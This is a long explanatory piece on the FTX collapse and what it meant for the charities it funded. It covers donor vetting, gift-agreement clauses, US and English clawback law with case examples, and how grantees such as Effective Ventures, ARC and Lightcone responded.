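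The public signs were weaker. Anyone could see that Bankman-Fried owned both an exchange and a firm that traded on it, and that he ran them from the Bahamas. In August 2022, the US agency that insures bank deposits publicly told FTX's American arm to stop suggesting that the agency insured customers' accounts. By then, the Future Fund had made most of its grants.

The movement had also had trouble with an earlier crypto donor, Ben Delo, a co-founder of the exchange BitMEX. After US prosecutors charged him over weak controls on money laundering, the Centre announced a due diligence policy and hired a firm to research anyone giving more than $20,000 a year. Effective Ventures therefore had a policy when FTX's money arrived, but Robinson could not tell how much effort had gone into applying it.

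### What the Effective Ventures investigation found

After FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with the company. It wanted to prepare for legal claims, show the British regulator that it was acting, and find out whether anyone should lose a position of influence. The investigators interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of documents. They found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the work, noted that this finding was consistent with the trial testimony of three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, who swore that only the three of them and Bankman-Fried had known. Legal fees for the investigation and related work came to more than $750,000.

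The finding is narrow. Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from the Effective Ventures board over its handling of FTX, says that some leaders ignored warning signs and promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person, which could be true even if nobody knew he was stealing. Effective Ventures has not published the details because, according to its announcement, *EV updates*, doing so could expose people who spoke in confidence and waive legal privilege. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Mintz looked into Kagan's complaint. Robinson opposes a further, public investigation, arguing that the people with the most to tell have the least reason to cooperate.

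### Could a grantee have known?

Commenters on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) disagree about what the 2018 complaints showed. One argues that lying to investors is close to proof of fraud, and that keeping all of Alameda's money in one pool was a further sign. Another replies that Alameda traded its own money, so it normally had nothing to keep separate, and that poor records pointed to incompetence. The reply is fair about the pool, since FTX had no customers until 2019, but it doesn't address the claim about investors.

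Professionals missed the fraud too. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital and Singapore's state investor Temasek both lost everything they had put into FTX. A court-appointed examiner found no evidence that Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm that did some work for FTX before the bankruptcy, knew about the fraud or ignored red flags, according to Protos' *We read the 230-page investigation into FTX so you don’t have to*. FTX's international and American exchanges had audited accounts, so a charity that asked whether FTX had an audit would have heard yes. If it had asked which companies the audits covered, it might have learned that Alameda had no audit, but many honest trading firms have no audit either.

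Still, the investors' mistake only partly excuses a nonprofit that made the same one. A venture fund expects many of its companies to fail, so it spreads its money widely. A nonprofit that gets most of its income from one donor has no such protection, so it needs stronger evidence than an investor does, although it usually has less.

It also has less money to spend on getting that evidence. One commenter on *We need an independent investigation* doubts that any effective altruist group outside FTX would have taken responsibility for an investigation costing $60,000 or more, or that anyone has spent that much investigating Dustin Moskovitz. That sum would have been 12% of the average Future Fund grant, or about $230 each if split among all 262 grants and investments. Grantees of a new and very large donor could share the cost of one investigator, though the donor might object, and the commenter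 thinks investigating someone that powerful takes a lot of financial independence.

A university researcher with a $100,000 grant could not reasonably have known about the theft at FTX. The leaders who had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried probably could not have known either, but they had enough reason to be cautious. When Elon Musk asked MacAskill in 2022 whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" That year, some Effective Ventures projects spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but not yet paid. Both would have been mistakes even if there had been no fraud. Someone with sincere charitable aims can still mislead investors, so evidence of Bankman-Fried's good intentions was not a reason to dismiss the complaints about his honesty.

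Effective Ventures now gives more weight to judgments of character and keeps a list of people whose money it will not take. Robinson still thinks its vetting would probably have missed the fraud at FTX, and that finding it would have taken at least an expert financial audit.

### Cryptocurrency, donor-advised funds, regranters and anonymous gifts

Cryptocurrency gifts can make even the first check difficult, because the public ledger shows the address that sent the payment but not who controls it. A charity can ask for payment from a named account at a regulated exchange, check the address against sanctions lists, sell the coins at once, and record the sale price. A dollar gift from a crypto fortune raises a different problem, because the fortune may consist largely of a token that the donor's own company issued.

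The legal donor of a gift from a donor-advised fund is the charity that runs the account. Checking that charity reveals nothing about the person behind the gift, so the recipient should ask who advises the account and vet that person as if they had paid directly. The adviser can only recommend grants, and an agreement the adviser signs does not oblige the fund to pay. This will matter in 2027 if Anthropic employees start moving large amounts of stock into such accounts.

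A regranter makes grants from a budget that a funder provides. Grantees often know and trust the regranter, who may have assumed that someone else vetted the funder. Grantees should ask whose money it is, which entity will pay, and who would bear the cost of a clawback. Because a fiscal sponsor answers for gifts to all its projects, it needs a veto over large gifts. Fundraisers also need to know which donors the sponsor would refuse, and some at Effective Ventures did not.

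The Charity Commission lets charities accept anonymous gifts if trustees watch for suspicious circumstances. For most large gifts, it is enough to keep the donor's name from the public while two board members and a lawyer know it. If nobody at the charity knows who the donor is, the board cannot tell whether the donor's wealth depends on the same asset as its other funders' wealth. A group that tests AI models could also unknowingly take money from an executive at the company it is testing.

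### What to put in the gift agreement

The payment schedule should give dates, amounts and the name of the paying entity, and state any condition clearly enough that an outsider could tell whether the charity has met it.

In the next clause, the donor states that they own the money, that it does not come from crime or from funds held for customers, that they can pay all their debts after making the gift, and that they know of no investigation. The donor also promises to report any change. A fraudster will sign all of this, but the clause gives the charity grounds to end the agreement if a statement proves false, and it may help with the good-faith defense if a bankruptcy court later asks what the charity believed.

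A clause on insolvency or scandal should name specific events, such as a criminal charge, a regulator's finding of fraud, or a payment more than 30 days late. If it says only "disrepute", the parties may argue about what the word means. After such an event, the charity should be free to refuse further payments, stop using the donor's name, and spend money it already holds on paying staff or closing a project in an orderly way. It should not promise to return the money.

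Naming rights should end after a fixed number of years, or sooner if one of those events occurs. Without these limits, an AI safety group could be left with a disgraced donor's name on a fellowship or research center, an awkward position some universities have faced with their buildings.

The gift agreement should let the charity disclose the gift and its size, and require the donor to get written consent before using the charity's name. FTX used the language of effective altruism in its advertisements, which gave the company some of the movement's reputation.

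The clause on findings matters most for a research organization. It can state, "The donor has no right to approve, delay or change any finding, or to choose who does the research." The agreement should also leave out any promise not to criticize the donor or the donor's companies. The Charity Commission warns that trustees may have to refuse a gift whose conditions are rigid enough to undermine the charity's independence. If the donor holds shares in an AI company, the charity should publish that fact alongside its work on the company.

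### Which clauses bind a bankruptcy estate

When a donor goes bankrupt, the estate takes over the donor's rights under the agreement and generally gets no more than the donor had. But the estate can also reverse certain payments. This separate power comes from statute and protects creditors who never signed the agreement, so the donor cannot waive it. The table describes the usual position in the United States, and a lawyer should check how it applies to any particular gift.

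| Clause | Effect on the estate |
|---|---|
| Promise to pay later installments | At most, the charity has a claim alongside other creditors |
| Statement that the gift is final | Blocks a demand under the agreement, but not a clawback |
| Donor's statements about the money | Do not block a clawback, but may be evidence of good faith |
| Charity may end the agreement if the donor goes bankrupt | Often unenforceable |
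| Charity may end it after a criminal charge or missed payment | More likely to hold, but may need the court's permission |
| Donor may reclaim unspent money | The estate can use this right |
| No donor control over findings | Binding, since the estate cannot inherit a right the donor never had |

American law overrides many clauses triggered by bankruptcy itself, so the agreement should also list earlier events as triggers. Even then, a charity should ask a lawyer before removing a bankrupt donor's name, because the court may treat the naming right as property of the bankruptcy estate.

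A donor's right to reclaim unspent money is easy to overlook because many standard grant agreements include it. If the donor goes bankrupt, the bankruptcy estate can use that right to demand the money without proving fraud or insolvency. Some foundations must be able to recover misused money, so the charity can limit the clause to misuse and have other leftover money go to a charity with a similar purpose. To protect future installments, the charity can also ask for a guarantee from someone whose wealth does not depend on the donor's. The guarantor would still owe the money if the donor went bankrupt.

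## When a bankruptcy court can take back a gift

The Bankruptcy Code (title 11 of the U.S. Code) lets a bankruptcy estate undo, or "avoid", certain payments that the bankrupt party made before filing, and collect the money from whoever received it. No gift agreement can waive this power. A scandal alone does not trigger it, since a disgraced donor who can pay every debt normally has no bankruptcy estate.

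A trustee usually brings the claims, but in a reorganization like FTX's, the company's new managers have the same powers. Some well-known cases instead involve a receiver, whom a court appoints outside bankruptcy to collect the assets of a fraudulent business. A receiver relies on state law, which is similar to bankruptcy law but not identical.

### Preferences and pledged grants

A preference is a payment of an existing debt shortly before bankruptcy that favored one creditor over the others. In *Union Bank v. Wolas* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court listed the five conditions in section 547 of the Code:

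- The payment benefits a creditor.
- It covers a debt that already existed.
- The payer was insolvent at the time.
- The payment came within 90 days before the bankruptcy.
- It gives the creditor a larger share than the creditor would otherwise have received.

For insiders, such as a company's directors, the look-back period is a year. The rule applies even if nobody did anything wrong. It stops a failing company from paying its favorite creditors in full and leaving little for the rest.

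A pure gift is rarely a preference, because the donor owed the charity nothing. A pledged grant is harder to classify. Suppose a donor signs an agreement in February to give $300,000 in three installments, pays one in September, and files for bankruptcy in November. The September payment looks like a preference if a court could have enforced the promise, because the charity was then a creditor. Otherwise, the payment was a gift. Section 547 requires an earlier, or "antecedent", debt. Bernstein's *Preference Actions, Part 4* explains that the Code does not define this term, so courts use its common-sense meaning of a debt that existed before the payment. Whether a charitable pledge creates a debt depends on state contract law, and some states enforce pledges more readily than others.

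An enforceable pledge exposes payments made in the 90 days before the funder's bankruptcy filing to a preference claim, but it may protect earlier payments from a fraudulent transfer claim, because paying off a debt counts as value. The charity may have a defense to the preference claim if the payment was ordinary for both sides, such as a regular quarterly installment. The National Law Review's *Two Recent Decisions Address the Pleading Standard for Preference Actions* (2026) describes a 2019 amendment that requires the estate to take account of reasonably knowable defenses.

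### Actual and constructive fraud

Most claims against charities rest on section 548, which covers fraudulent transfers in the two years before filing. To prove actual fraud, the estate must show that the payer meant to "hinder, delay, or defraud" a creditor. The charity's intentions are irrelevant at this stage. Payers rarely put their intent in writing, so courts infer it from circumstances such as secrecy or a large transfer just before a lawsuit.

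Constructive fraud requires no bad intent. The estate must show that the payer received less than reasonably equivalent value and was in financial trouble. The second condition is met if the payer was insolvent, became insolvent because of the payment, kept too little capital to run the business, or expected to run up debts it could not repay. A gift fails the value test almost by definition, so the argument is usually about the donor's finances. Slenn, in *Fraudulent Donations to Charity*, calls the word "fraud" misleading here, and the model state law changed its term from "fraudulent transfer" to "voidable transaction" in 2014.

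The date of the gift can therefore decide the case. A donor with $100 million in AI shares and $60 million in debts might give $10 million of the shares to a safety group. The donor would still be solvent, with $90 million in shares. If the shares then halved in value, the donor would be insolvent, with $45 million against $60 million of debt, but the gift was probably not constructively fraudulent. A second gift made after the fall probably would be.

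Section 548(c) lets a recipient keep a payment that it took "for value and in good faith", but only to the extent that it gave value to the bankrupt party. A charity that gave nothing in return has no defense under this rule, even if it acted in good faith and vetted the donor thoroughly. Careful records help mainly when the charity can argue that it gave some value, as with a pledge or a paid research contract.

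### Ponzi schemes and the presumption of fraud

A Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with money from later ones. From the beginning, it owes more than it has, and its organizer must know that the last investors will lose their money. Many courts therefore presume that any payment that furthers the scheme was made with intent to defraud, so the estate doesn't have to prove intent for each one.

*Scholes v. Lehmann* (1995) is the best-known case against charities. Michael Douglas ran a Ponzi scheme through several companies, which gave investors' money to religious charities. The charities spent it on projects such as earthquake relief in San Francisco and a children's dormitory in Africa. A receiver for the companies sued the charities under Illinois law, and the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held that they had to repay the money. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that the companies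 were legally separate from Douglas and that he had harmed them by giving away their money. Once the receiver had replaced him, the companies could sue to recover it.

According to Slenn, the charities' lawyer warned that charities would have to hold annual "fraud balls" to raise money for such judgments. Posner found the charities' arguments appealing but thought they should take them to the legislature. He suggested that charities could keep cash reserves or buy insurance, and conceded that screening donors "hardly seems feasible".

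The charity won in *American Cancer Society v. Cook* (2012), where a receiver sought to recover $240,000 given by an oil and gas business called Giant Operating. The trial court had found a "Ponzi-like scheme" and presumed fraud. The Fifth Circuit reversed because the receiver's evidence did not show that any investor had been paid with another investor's money. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Court Reverses 'Ponzi-Like' Fraudulent Transfer Ruling* (2012) quotes the court as writing that "[n]ot all securities frauds are Ponzi schemes." The Fifth Circuit also found no evidence that the gifts had furthered any fraud.

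The charity may have been lucky. Phelps (2012), in *Charities*, notes that the receiver had also claimed constructive fraud, for which the donors' intentions would not have mattered, but none of the judges dealt with that claim. The case therefore shows that a receiver has to prove the Ponzi scheme, but leaves open whether a charity can keep a gift from an insolvent fraudster.

Other judges reject the presumption itself. In *Finn v. Alliance Bank* (2015), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state's statute contains no special rule for Ponzi schemes, so a receiver must prove fraud for each transfer. This reading fits the statute's words better, since they refer to a particular transfer and not to the whole business. The presumption makes more sense for payments to investors than for gifts, because a Ponzi scheme would collapse at once if it stopped paying investors but could stop making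 gifts and continue.

Gifts can still advance a fraud. Tom Petters, a Minnesota businessman, ran a $3.65 billion Ponzi scheme, and a bankruptcy judge in his case reasoned that public displays of charity attract new investors and hide dishonesty. Chan, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, cites interviews in which a Ponzi scheme's victims named charitable works more often than any other influence on their decision to invest. FTX's advertising used the language of effective altruism, so its estate could have made a similar argument. But an exchange that secretly spends its customers' deposits is not obviously a Ponzi scheme, and without the presumption the estate would have had to prove the purpose of each gift.

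### The 1998 protection for donations

In the 1990s, bankruptcy trustees began suing churches for the tithes of ordinary people who had gone bankrupt. Some courts agreed that the donors had received nothing of equivalent value. The law professor Douglas Laycock told Congress that 97% of consumer bankruptcies had no assets to distribute, so churches would become the main source of money for the credit industry. Congress responded by passing the Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998.

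The Act protects a gift from a constructive fraud claim if it is no more than 15% of the donor's gross income for that year. A larger gift also qualifies if it is consistent with the donor's past giving. The donor must be an individual, not a company, and the gift must be cash or a financial instrument. Shares qualify, but it is less clear whether cryptocurrency does. The Act does not protect any gift against a claim of actual fraud.

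A donor who goes slightly over the limit may lose the protection entirely. In *McGough* (2013), the Tenth Circuit let a trustee recover all of a couple's gifts to a church, not just the part above 15%. The church objected that giving one cent too much could cost a donor protection for the whole gift, but the court held that the statute's wording was clear. Another appeals court, in New York, has held that all of a year's gifts count together, so splitting a donation into small checks does not help.

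Fifteen percent of a very rich person's income can be a small amount. A founder might have $1 billion in shares but a gross income of only $2 million, so the limit would be $300,000. A $5 million gift would be more than sixteen times that. Selling the shares would raise the founder's income for that year, but giving them away usually would not. The exception for past practice is little help to people who have just started giving, like many of Anthropic's employees. These donors are no more likely to go bankrupt than other rich people, but a charity should not assume that the Act covers their gifts.

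Where the Act does apply, section 544(b) of the U.S. Code stops the estate from using state law to get around it. Once the bankruptcy begins, the section also blocks anyone else's claim to the same gift. A receivership does not block these claims, so the charities in cases like *Scholes* have only the protection that state law gives them.

### The church that had to repay $569,435

A donation can be at risk even when the donor is not bankrupt. Health Diagnostic Laboratory, a blood-testing company in Virginia, paid its sales agent, BlueWave, more than $220 million in commissions between 2010 and 2014. Courts later held that the sales agreement broke federal law and was void, so the laboratory had received no legal value for its money. Meanwhile, one of BlueWave's principals, who also owned shares in the laboratory, had given $1,085,000 to First United Methodist Church in Centre, Alabama.

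In *Arrowsmith v. First United Methodist Church* (2023), a Virginia bankruptcy court ordered the church to repay $569,435. Section 550 of the Bankruptcy Code lets an estate recover an avoided payment from the initial recipient and from anyone who received the money later. A later recipient can keep it by showing they took it for value, in good faith and without knowing that the original payment was voidable. According to Meaden & Moore's *Church ordered to return more than $500,000 in donations*, the church argued that the donor had received the emotional benefits of giving and that the congregation did good works in the community. The court held that value had to be a tangible economic benefit. The church had already spent more than half the donations, but the law makes no allowance for hardship.

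The sum depended on how an accountant traced money through the donor's mixed bank accounts. Suppose an account holds $60,000 of clean money and $40,000 from the bankrupt company. The donor buys a car for $50,000 and then gives a church $30,000. Under the "lowest intermediate balance" rule, the clean money leaves first, so it pays for the car and $10,000 of the gift. The church would owe the other $20,000. The estate's expert calculated $569,435 under this rule and $845,015 under a different one, and the court chose the first method. The church had not hired an expert, so nobody proposed a lower figure.

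Two other churches in the same bankruptcy relied on the 1998 Act. In June 2024 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re Health Diagnostic Laboratory, Inc* (2024), rejected their defense because Congress had added the protection to sections 544 and 548 but not to section 550. The defense would have failed anyway, because the donor was not the bankrupt party. The churches had to repay almost $1.4 million, even though both sides agreed that the churches had not known where the money came from.

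The court noted that the question seemed to be new, so other courts may disagree. *A Trustee's Dilemma*, an article by the trustee and his lawyer (Arrowsmith and Falabella), defends the result, arguing that Congress wanted to protect people's right to tithe more than it wanted to protect churches. They won the case, so they are not neutral, but the statute's wording supports them. That wording also creates a risk for charities that rely on a company's founder. A personal gift from the founder looks like the kind that Congress protected, but the 15% rule may not help if the money came from a company that later goes bankrupt.

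### What counts as value

Courts disagree about how much a donor has to receive in return. Rothstein Rosenfeldt Adler, a Florida law firm at the center of a $1.2 billion Ponzi scheme, had paid a charity for auction items and under a pledge. In the firm's bankruptcy, the court let the charity keep the money, finding that the pledge was a routine agreement made in good faith and that the gifts had raised the firm's profile in the community. The Virginia court would probably not have accepted a higher profile as value unless someone could put a figure on it.

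The charity's better argument is that the donor owed it money. Section 548 defines value to include the satisfaction of an existing debt, so a donor who pays an enforceable pledge receives value because the payment cancels the debt. But the same section also lets the estate avoid obligations. If the donor was insolvent when it signed the pledge, signed within the look-back period and got nothing in return, the estate can seek to avoid the pledge and then argue that there was no valid debt to satisfy. A pledge is therefore much better protection if the donor was clearly solvent when signing it.

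In *Janvey v. Golf Channel*, the courts had to decide whether value means value to creditors or value on the open market. Allen Stanford, who ran a multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme, had paid the Golf Channel about $5.9 million for television advertising, and his receiver wanted the money back. In 2015 the Fifth Circuit ruled for the receiver, reasoning that advertising a Ponzi scheme did nothing for its creditors. It then withdrew that decision and asked the Texas Supreme Court how to read the state's statute.

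The Texas court answered in 2016 that the channel had given value if it had fully performed a lawful, arm's-length contract at a fair market price in the ordinary course of its business. Airtime had a market value even if the buyer was a fraud. The Fifth Circuit accepted this answer and let the channel keep the money, but noted that it read "value" differently in the Bankruptcy Code. The Texas rule protects suppliers, who cannot audit every customer, but it means that Stanford's victims helped pay for advertisements that may have drawn them in.

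Neither reading helps an AI safety group that used a grant to publish research for everyone, because the donor did not buy anything. A group that sold the same donor a security review at a market price would have a strong defense in Texas and a reasonable one elsewhere. Relabeling a gift as a contract will not work, since a court will look at what the donor received and what it was worth.

### Fiscal sponsors, regranters and donor-advised funds

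An organization that only passes money along may escape liability as a "conduit". In *In re Engler* (2013), a Florida church collected donations for a separate group that was building houses in Jamaica and did not yet have charity status. The money went into the church's general account, but the church tracked it separately and had to spend it on the project. The court held that the church was not the initial recipient and owed nothing.

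A fiscal sponsor may struggle to defend itself as a mere conduit. In the federal circuit that includes Virginia, an organization counts as the initial recipient if it had legal control over the money and the ability to exercise it. US tax rules generally expect a sponsor to keep that kind of control, so a sponsor that claims to be a conduit may contradict its own agreements. It should still track each project's money separately, because the defense will almost certainly fail without those records.

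Regranting can spread a claim to people who never dealt with the original donor. In February 2026 a Delaware judge, Craig Goldblatt, considered a case in which a property investor, Elchonon Schwartz, had taken money from his companies and paid $250,000 of it to an unrelated business. The estate had already settled with Schwartz and released him. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Bankruptcy Court* (2026), Goldblatt ruled that the estate could still sue the business without suing Schwartz. If Schwartz had to be a defendant, he wrote, the later recipients would have "get-out-of-jail free cards". But the estate had to ask the court to avoid the original payment in the same lawsuit. The complaint had not done this, so he dismissed it and allowed the estate to amend it.

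Most courts do not require the estate to sue the initial recipient, but the Tenth Circuit does. A regranter's grantees should therefore make sure that any settlement it reaches with the estate releases them by name. The estate can collect the same money only once, so a regranter protects its grantees if it repays in full, but may not if it repays half.

The same rules apply to donor-advised funds. The charity that runs the account is the initial recipient, and a safety group that gets a grant from it is a later recipient. Nobody can recover the grant unless the original gift was voidable. In that case, the group could have to repay it, because it has probably given no value in return.

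### State law and the deadline to sue

Section 544(b) lets the estate use any claim that one of the bankrupt party's unsecured creditors could have brought under other law. Most states allow claims over payments from about the last four years, twice as long as section 548 allows. In the Health Diagnostic Laboratory case, the estate used a federal debt-collection law instead of state law and reached payments from 2010, five years before the bankruptcy.

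Some states limit claims against charities. In 2012, while the Petters trustee was suing to recover money, Minnesota cut its look-back period for charitable gifts from six years to two and applied the change to pending cases. Chan reports that the trustee, Doug Kelley, expected that he could then recover only half of the $445 million he was seeking. Newer gifts are also safe in Minnesota if the donor did not intend to defraud anyone and stayed within a 15% limit like the federal one. Georgia lets a claimant recover from a charity only if the charity knew, or should have known, that the gift was voidable.

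A charity may not get to choose which state's law applies. In 2014 the National Christian Foundation asked a Florida bankruptcy court to apply Minnesota law, which might have blocked the claims against it. The court instead applied Georgia law, whose protection did not cover older gifts.

Under section 546(a) of the U.S. Code, the estate must normally sue within two years of the start of the bankruptcy, though the deadline can be later if a trustee takes over during that time. After a court sets aside a payment, section 550 gives the estate another year to try to recover it, unless the bankruptcy case closes sooner. That is how a South Carolina church, one of the two in the 2024 ruling, came to be sued in 2022 over donations that had begun in 2011.

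### Three gifts from FTX

This example applies these rules to three hypothetical gifts of $500,000 from an FTX company to a safety group. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, so the 90-day period for preferences began on August 13, 2022, the two-year period under section 548 began on November 11, 2020, and a four-year period under state law began on November 11, 2018.

| Date of gift | Time before filing | Preference claim? | Section 548 claim? | State-law claim? |
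|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | About 2 months | Only if it paid a debt | Yes | Yes |
| March 2021 | About 20 months | No | Yes | Yes |
| June 2019 | About 41 months | No | No | Yes |

"Yes" means only that the gift is recent enough. The estate still has to prove its case, which gets harder as gifts get older.

The September 2022 gift is the most exposed to clawback. FTX collapsed two months later, so an accountant should be able to show easily that FTX was already insolvent when the gift was made. If the payment was an installment of a grant promised in February, the group could argue that it satisfied a debt, but the estate could respond with a preference claim or challenge the promise itself.

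To recover the March 2021 gift, the estate has to reconstruct what FTX owed its customers 20 months before it failed, or prove that its managers meant to cheat them. Either is possible, but would cost far more than working out whether the company was insolvent in September 2022. A group with good lawyers could use that cost to bargain for a smaller settlement.

The June 2019 gift is the safest, because only state law applies to it and FTX had opened a month earlier. Prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2019, but the estate would have to show that the company was already insolvent or acting dishonestly in June. The claim would fail under Minnesota's two-year rule, and Georgia's rule would require proof that the group knew or should have known.

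If Bankman-Fried had made the March 2021 gift personally with money he took from FTX, the group would be a later recipient. The Virginia ruling suggests that the 1998 Act would not protect the group, even if the gift was less than 15% of his income.

FTX's estate had until November 11, 2024 to bring claims like these, unless the group had agreed to extend the deadline. Lawyers often ask for such an agreement while they negotiate. Signing one may avoid an immediate lawsuit, but the group gives up the chance to argue that the estate sued too late, which could defeat the claim entirely.

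### English law

English law is similar but has no 15% rule. Under the Insolvency Act 1986, a court can reverse a gift that a company made in the two years before its insolvency if the company could not pay its debts at the time or became unable to pay them because of the gift. For individual donors the period is five years, but the donor must have been insolvent if the gift was made more than two years before the bankruptcy. There is no fixed look-back period if the donor made the gift to put money beyond the reach of creditors. Preferences are harder to prove than in the United States, because the payer must have wanted to put the creditor it paid in a better position.

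English judges also have wide discretion over what to order, so a charity that has spent the money can ask for leniency. A group with both a British and an American charity, as Effective Ventures had, should find out which one received each payment.

### Should charities have to repay?

The case for protecting charities is strongest when they have spent the money in good faith. The donor's victims had no say in the gift, but neither did the charity's current donors and the people it serves, who would bear the burden of repayment. Most charities cannot investigate a donor as a bank would. After Minnesota changed its law, the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits argued that reclaiming donations "after the fact is unreasonable" and could cause serious financial hardship.

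The victims, however, did not choose to give anything, and it is hard to tell them that their money went to a good cause somebody else picked. A customer who goes unpaid loses their own savings, while a charity that returns a gift loses money it got for nothing. Some charities are also far richer than the victims, who in the Petters case included people prosecutors described as elderly, sick or disabled.

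FTX estimated in early court filings that it might have more than a million creditors. Recovering one $500,000 grant would give them about 50 cents each on average, before legal fees, and could force a small safety group to lay off several people. Recovering all $132 million that the Future Fund had spent by June 2022 would give them about $132 each. Exempting every charity would therefore cost each creditor a meaningful sum, and a trustee who has a duty to creditors can't easily make exceptions.

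Minnesota's time limit makes the risk predictable but takes little account of who deserves the money. A charity can keep a gift it received 25 months ago even if the money is still in the bank, but may have to repay one it received 23 months ago even if the money is spent. Georgia's knowledge test protects innocent charities, including those that still have the money. Extending the federal 15% rule to companies would protect too much. CNBC reported in 2022 that FTX's 2021 revenue was about $1 billion. If a company's income meant its revenue, the limit would have been about $150 million, more than the Future Fund had spent by June 2022.

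A narrower reform would require an innocent charity to return only the money it had not yet spent on its mission. This would protect the charities that repayment hurts most and give victims the unspent money. But it would also reward charities for spending quickly, and a large university could claim that any particular dollar had gone to salaries. Legislators could reduce both problems by protecting only spending that the charity would not otherwise have made, though that would be harder to prove. Congress could apply the same rule to later recipients, who are even less able to check the money's original source.

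For now, charities carry most of the risk, and insurance, which Posner suggested, has not solved the problem. Slenn warns that many policies exclude such repayments, because insurers and some courts treat them as returning money the recipient never had a right to keep. In 2022 a federal court in Ohio ruled that insurers did not have to cover a bank's $32 million settlement with a bankruptcy trustee, because the bank had accepted some of the payments without good faith. A year earlier, a Delaware court had rejected a similar objection to covering a $120 million settlement. That policy let the insured company rely on whichever state's law most favored coverage, and a charity that expects large gifts can ask its insurer for the same clause.

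## Responding when a funder collapses

Charities usually cannot insure against a clawback, so how much they lose when a funder collapses depends partly on how they respond. Some organizations that took money from FTX still had it and returned it with little trouble. Others had already spent it, and the bankruptcy estate sued at least one of them.

### The first days

An organization should stop spending the funder's money on the day it hears the news and move what is left into a separate account. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, received $1.25 million from FTX's foundation in 2022. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC announced that it would set aside the full amount until it was clear how to return it. ARC called the decision particularly straightforward because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. An organization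 that pays salaries out of the grant has to find other money for them or start cutting costs immediately.

The British half of Effective Ventures is the best-documented case, because the Charity Commission later examined its response. Eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, the charity reported to the Commission that it held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. The trustees ring-fenced this money and excluded the two trustees connected with FTX from all discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy. They also obtained a "defence against money laundering" from the National Crime Agency. This defence protects people who suspect that property they are about to handle came from crime, and a British charity may need it even to give money back.

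The Commission opened a formal inquiry in December 2022 and published its findings in May 2024. It concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse. Most of its criticism concerned earlier years. Until October 2022, new trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest. The charity had not followed its own financial policies or reviewed them regularly as it grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. Its income had tripled to £55.7 million in the year to June 2022, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024).

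These trustees had an easier task than many because the money they ring-fenced was worth about as much as the $4.2 million the charity eventually repaid. They never had to choose between repaying the funder's estate and paying staff, so the inquiry offers little guidance to trustees who have already spent the money.

The organization also needs a list of every payment from the funder and its affiliates, with the date, amount, purpose, source account and how much is unspent. The dates determine which look-back periods apply. The paying entity may not be the one named in the grant agreement. FTX's bankruptcy filing covered 134 entities, and some grants came from companies among them, such as Alameda and North Dimension. Others came from FTX's nonprofit foundation, which the filing did not cover. The estate could still try to recover the foundation's grants by tracing the money to later recipients,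 but this called for a different legal argument.

Payments the funder made to others on the organization's behalf also belong on the list. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion sites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, bought a property in 2022. FTX covered a $1 million deposit, which an escrow company was holding when the sale closed on November 4. FTX failed a week later, before the deposit was returned, and the escrow company could not reach anyone at North Dimension. According to Oliver Habryka, Lightcone's director, the escrow company still had the money in May 2024, when the estate included it in a lawsuit against Lightcone. Habryka says Lightcone never owned it.

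Staff should keep every email and message about the funder, including embarrassing ones. The estate may ask for them, and a judge may take missing messages as a sign that someone had something to hide.

### Replacing the money that will not come

A grantee should count the funder's unpaid pledges as zero in its budget. If it has an enforceable promise, it can file a claim as a creditor, but in late 2022 nobody knew whether FTX would have anything left for creditors other than customers. A grantee that has also received money from the funder should ask a lawyer before filing, because the court can refuse the claim while the grantee still owes the estate money.

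Other donors offered help quickly, though on a much smaller scale than the Future Fund. Two days after the bankruptcy, Nonlinear, a small effective altruist organization, offered bridge funding of less than $10,000 to grantees who filled in a ten-minute form. The money came from its staff and other individuals. Jaan Tallinn doubled the Survival and Flourishing Fund's budgets for rapid grants, according to *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets*.

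Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest remaining funder, paused most new grants for work on the long-term future, but continued to honor existing commitments and consider urgent requests. It also invited applications from Future Fund grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity and building the effective altruist community, including those who had never received their promised money and those who wanted to set money aside to return it. It promised to consider the value of stability. But it was raising its standards just as more people needed its help, and it warned that a sizeable fraction of applicants might get nothing.

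Through the program, Open Philanthropy also recommended $753,162 for career transitions among individual Future Fund grantees, giving them time to find other work. That total excludes its grants to affected organizations.

A commenter on Open Philanthropy's announcement suggested that it guarantee to cover any clawbacks, which might have been cheap and would have spared grantees a lot of worry. A staff member replied that Open Philanthropy did not expect to do so. Another commenter pointed out that people sue more readily and hold out for larger settlements when they know the defendant has insurance. An estate would do the same if it knew that a billionaire would cover every grantee's clawbacks.

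Donors can still pay for a settlement after the charity has negotiated it. Effective Ventures paid the estate with money that came from FTX or from another donor who had agreed to this use, so its projects could assure supporters that new donations would not go to FTX's creditors. But when Lightcone's Habryka asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023 for money to return to the creditors, Open Philanthropy declined, and the fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts.

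### Answering the estate

In December 2022 FTX's new managers invited recipients of FTX money to return it voluntarily. Molly (2022), a lawyer at Open Philanthropy, told grantees that this might suit people who wanted to repay urgently, but strongly recommended speaking to a bankruptcy lawyer first. A commenter noticed that the estate was threatening to charge interest only from the date it filed a lawsuit, so grantees who took a few months to get advice would owe no extra interest.

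A lawyer can say which payments are most at risk of clawback, who else the estate could sue, and what it would cost to negotiate or go to trial. Individual grantees may also need a tax adviser. In the United States, someone who received a grant as self-employment income in 2022 and repaid it in 2023 might owe payroll taxes for 2022 and get no matching relief for 2023.

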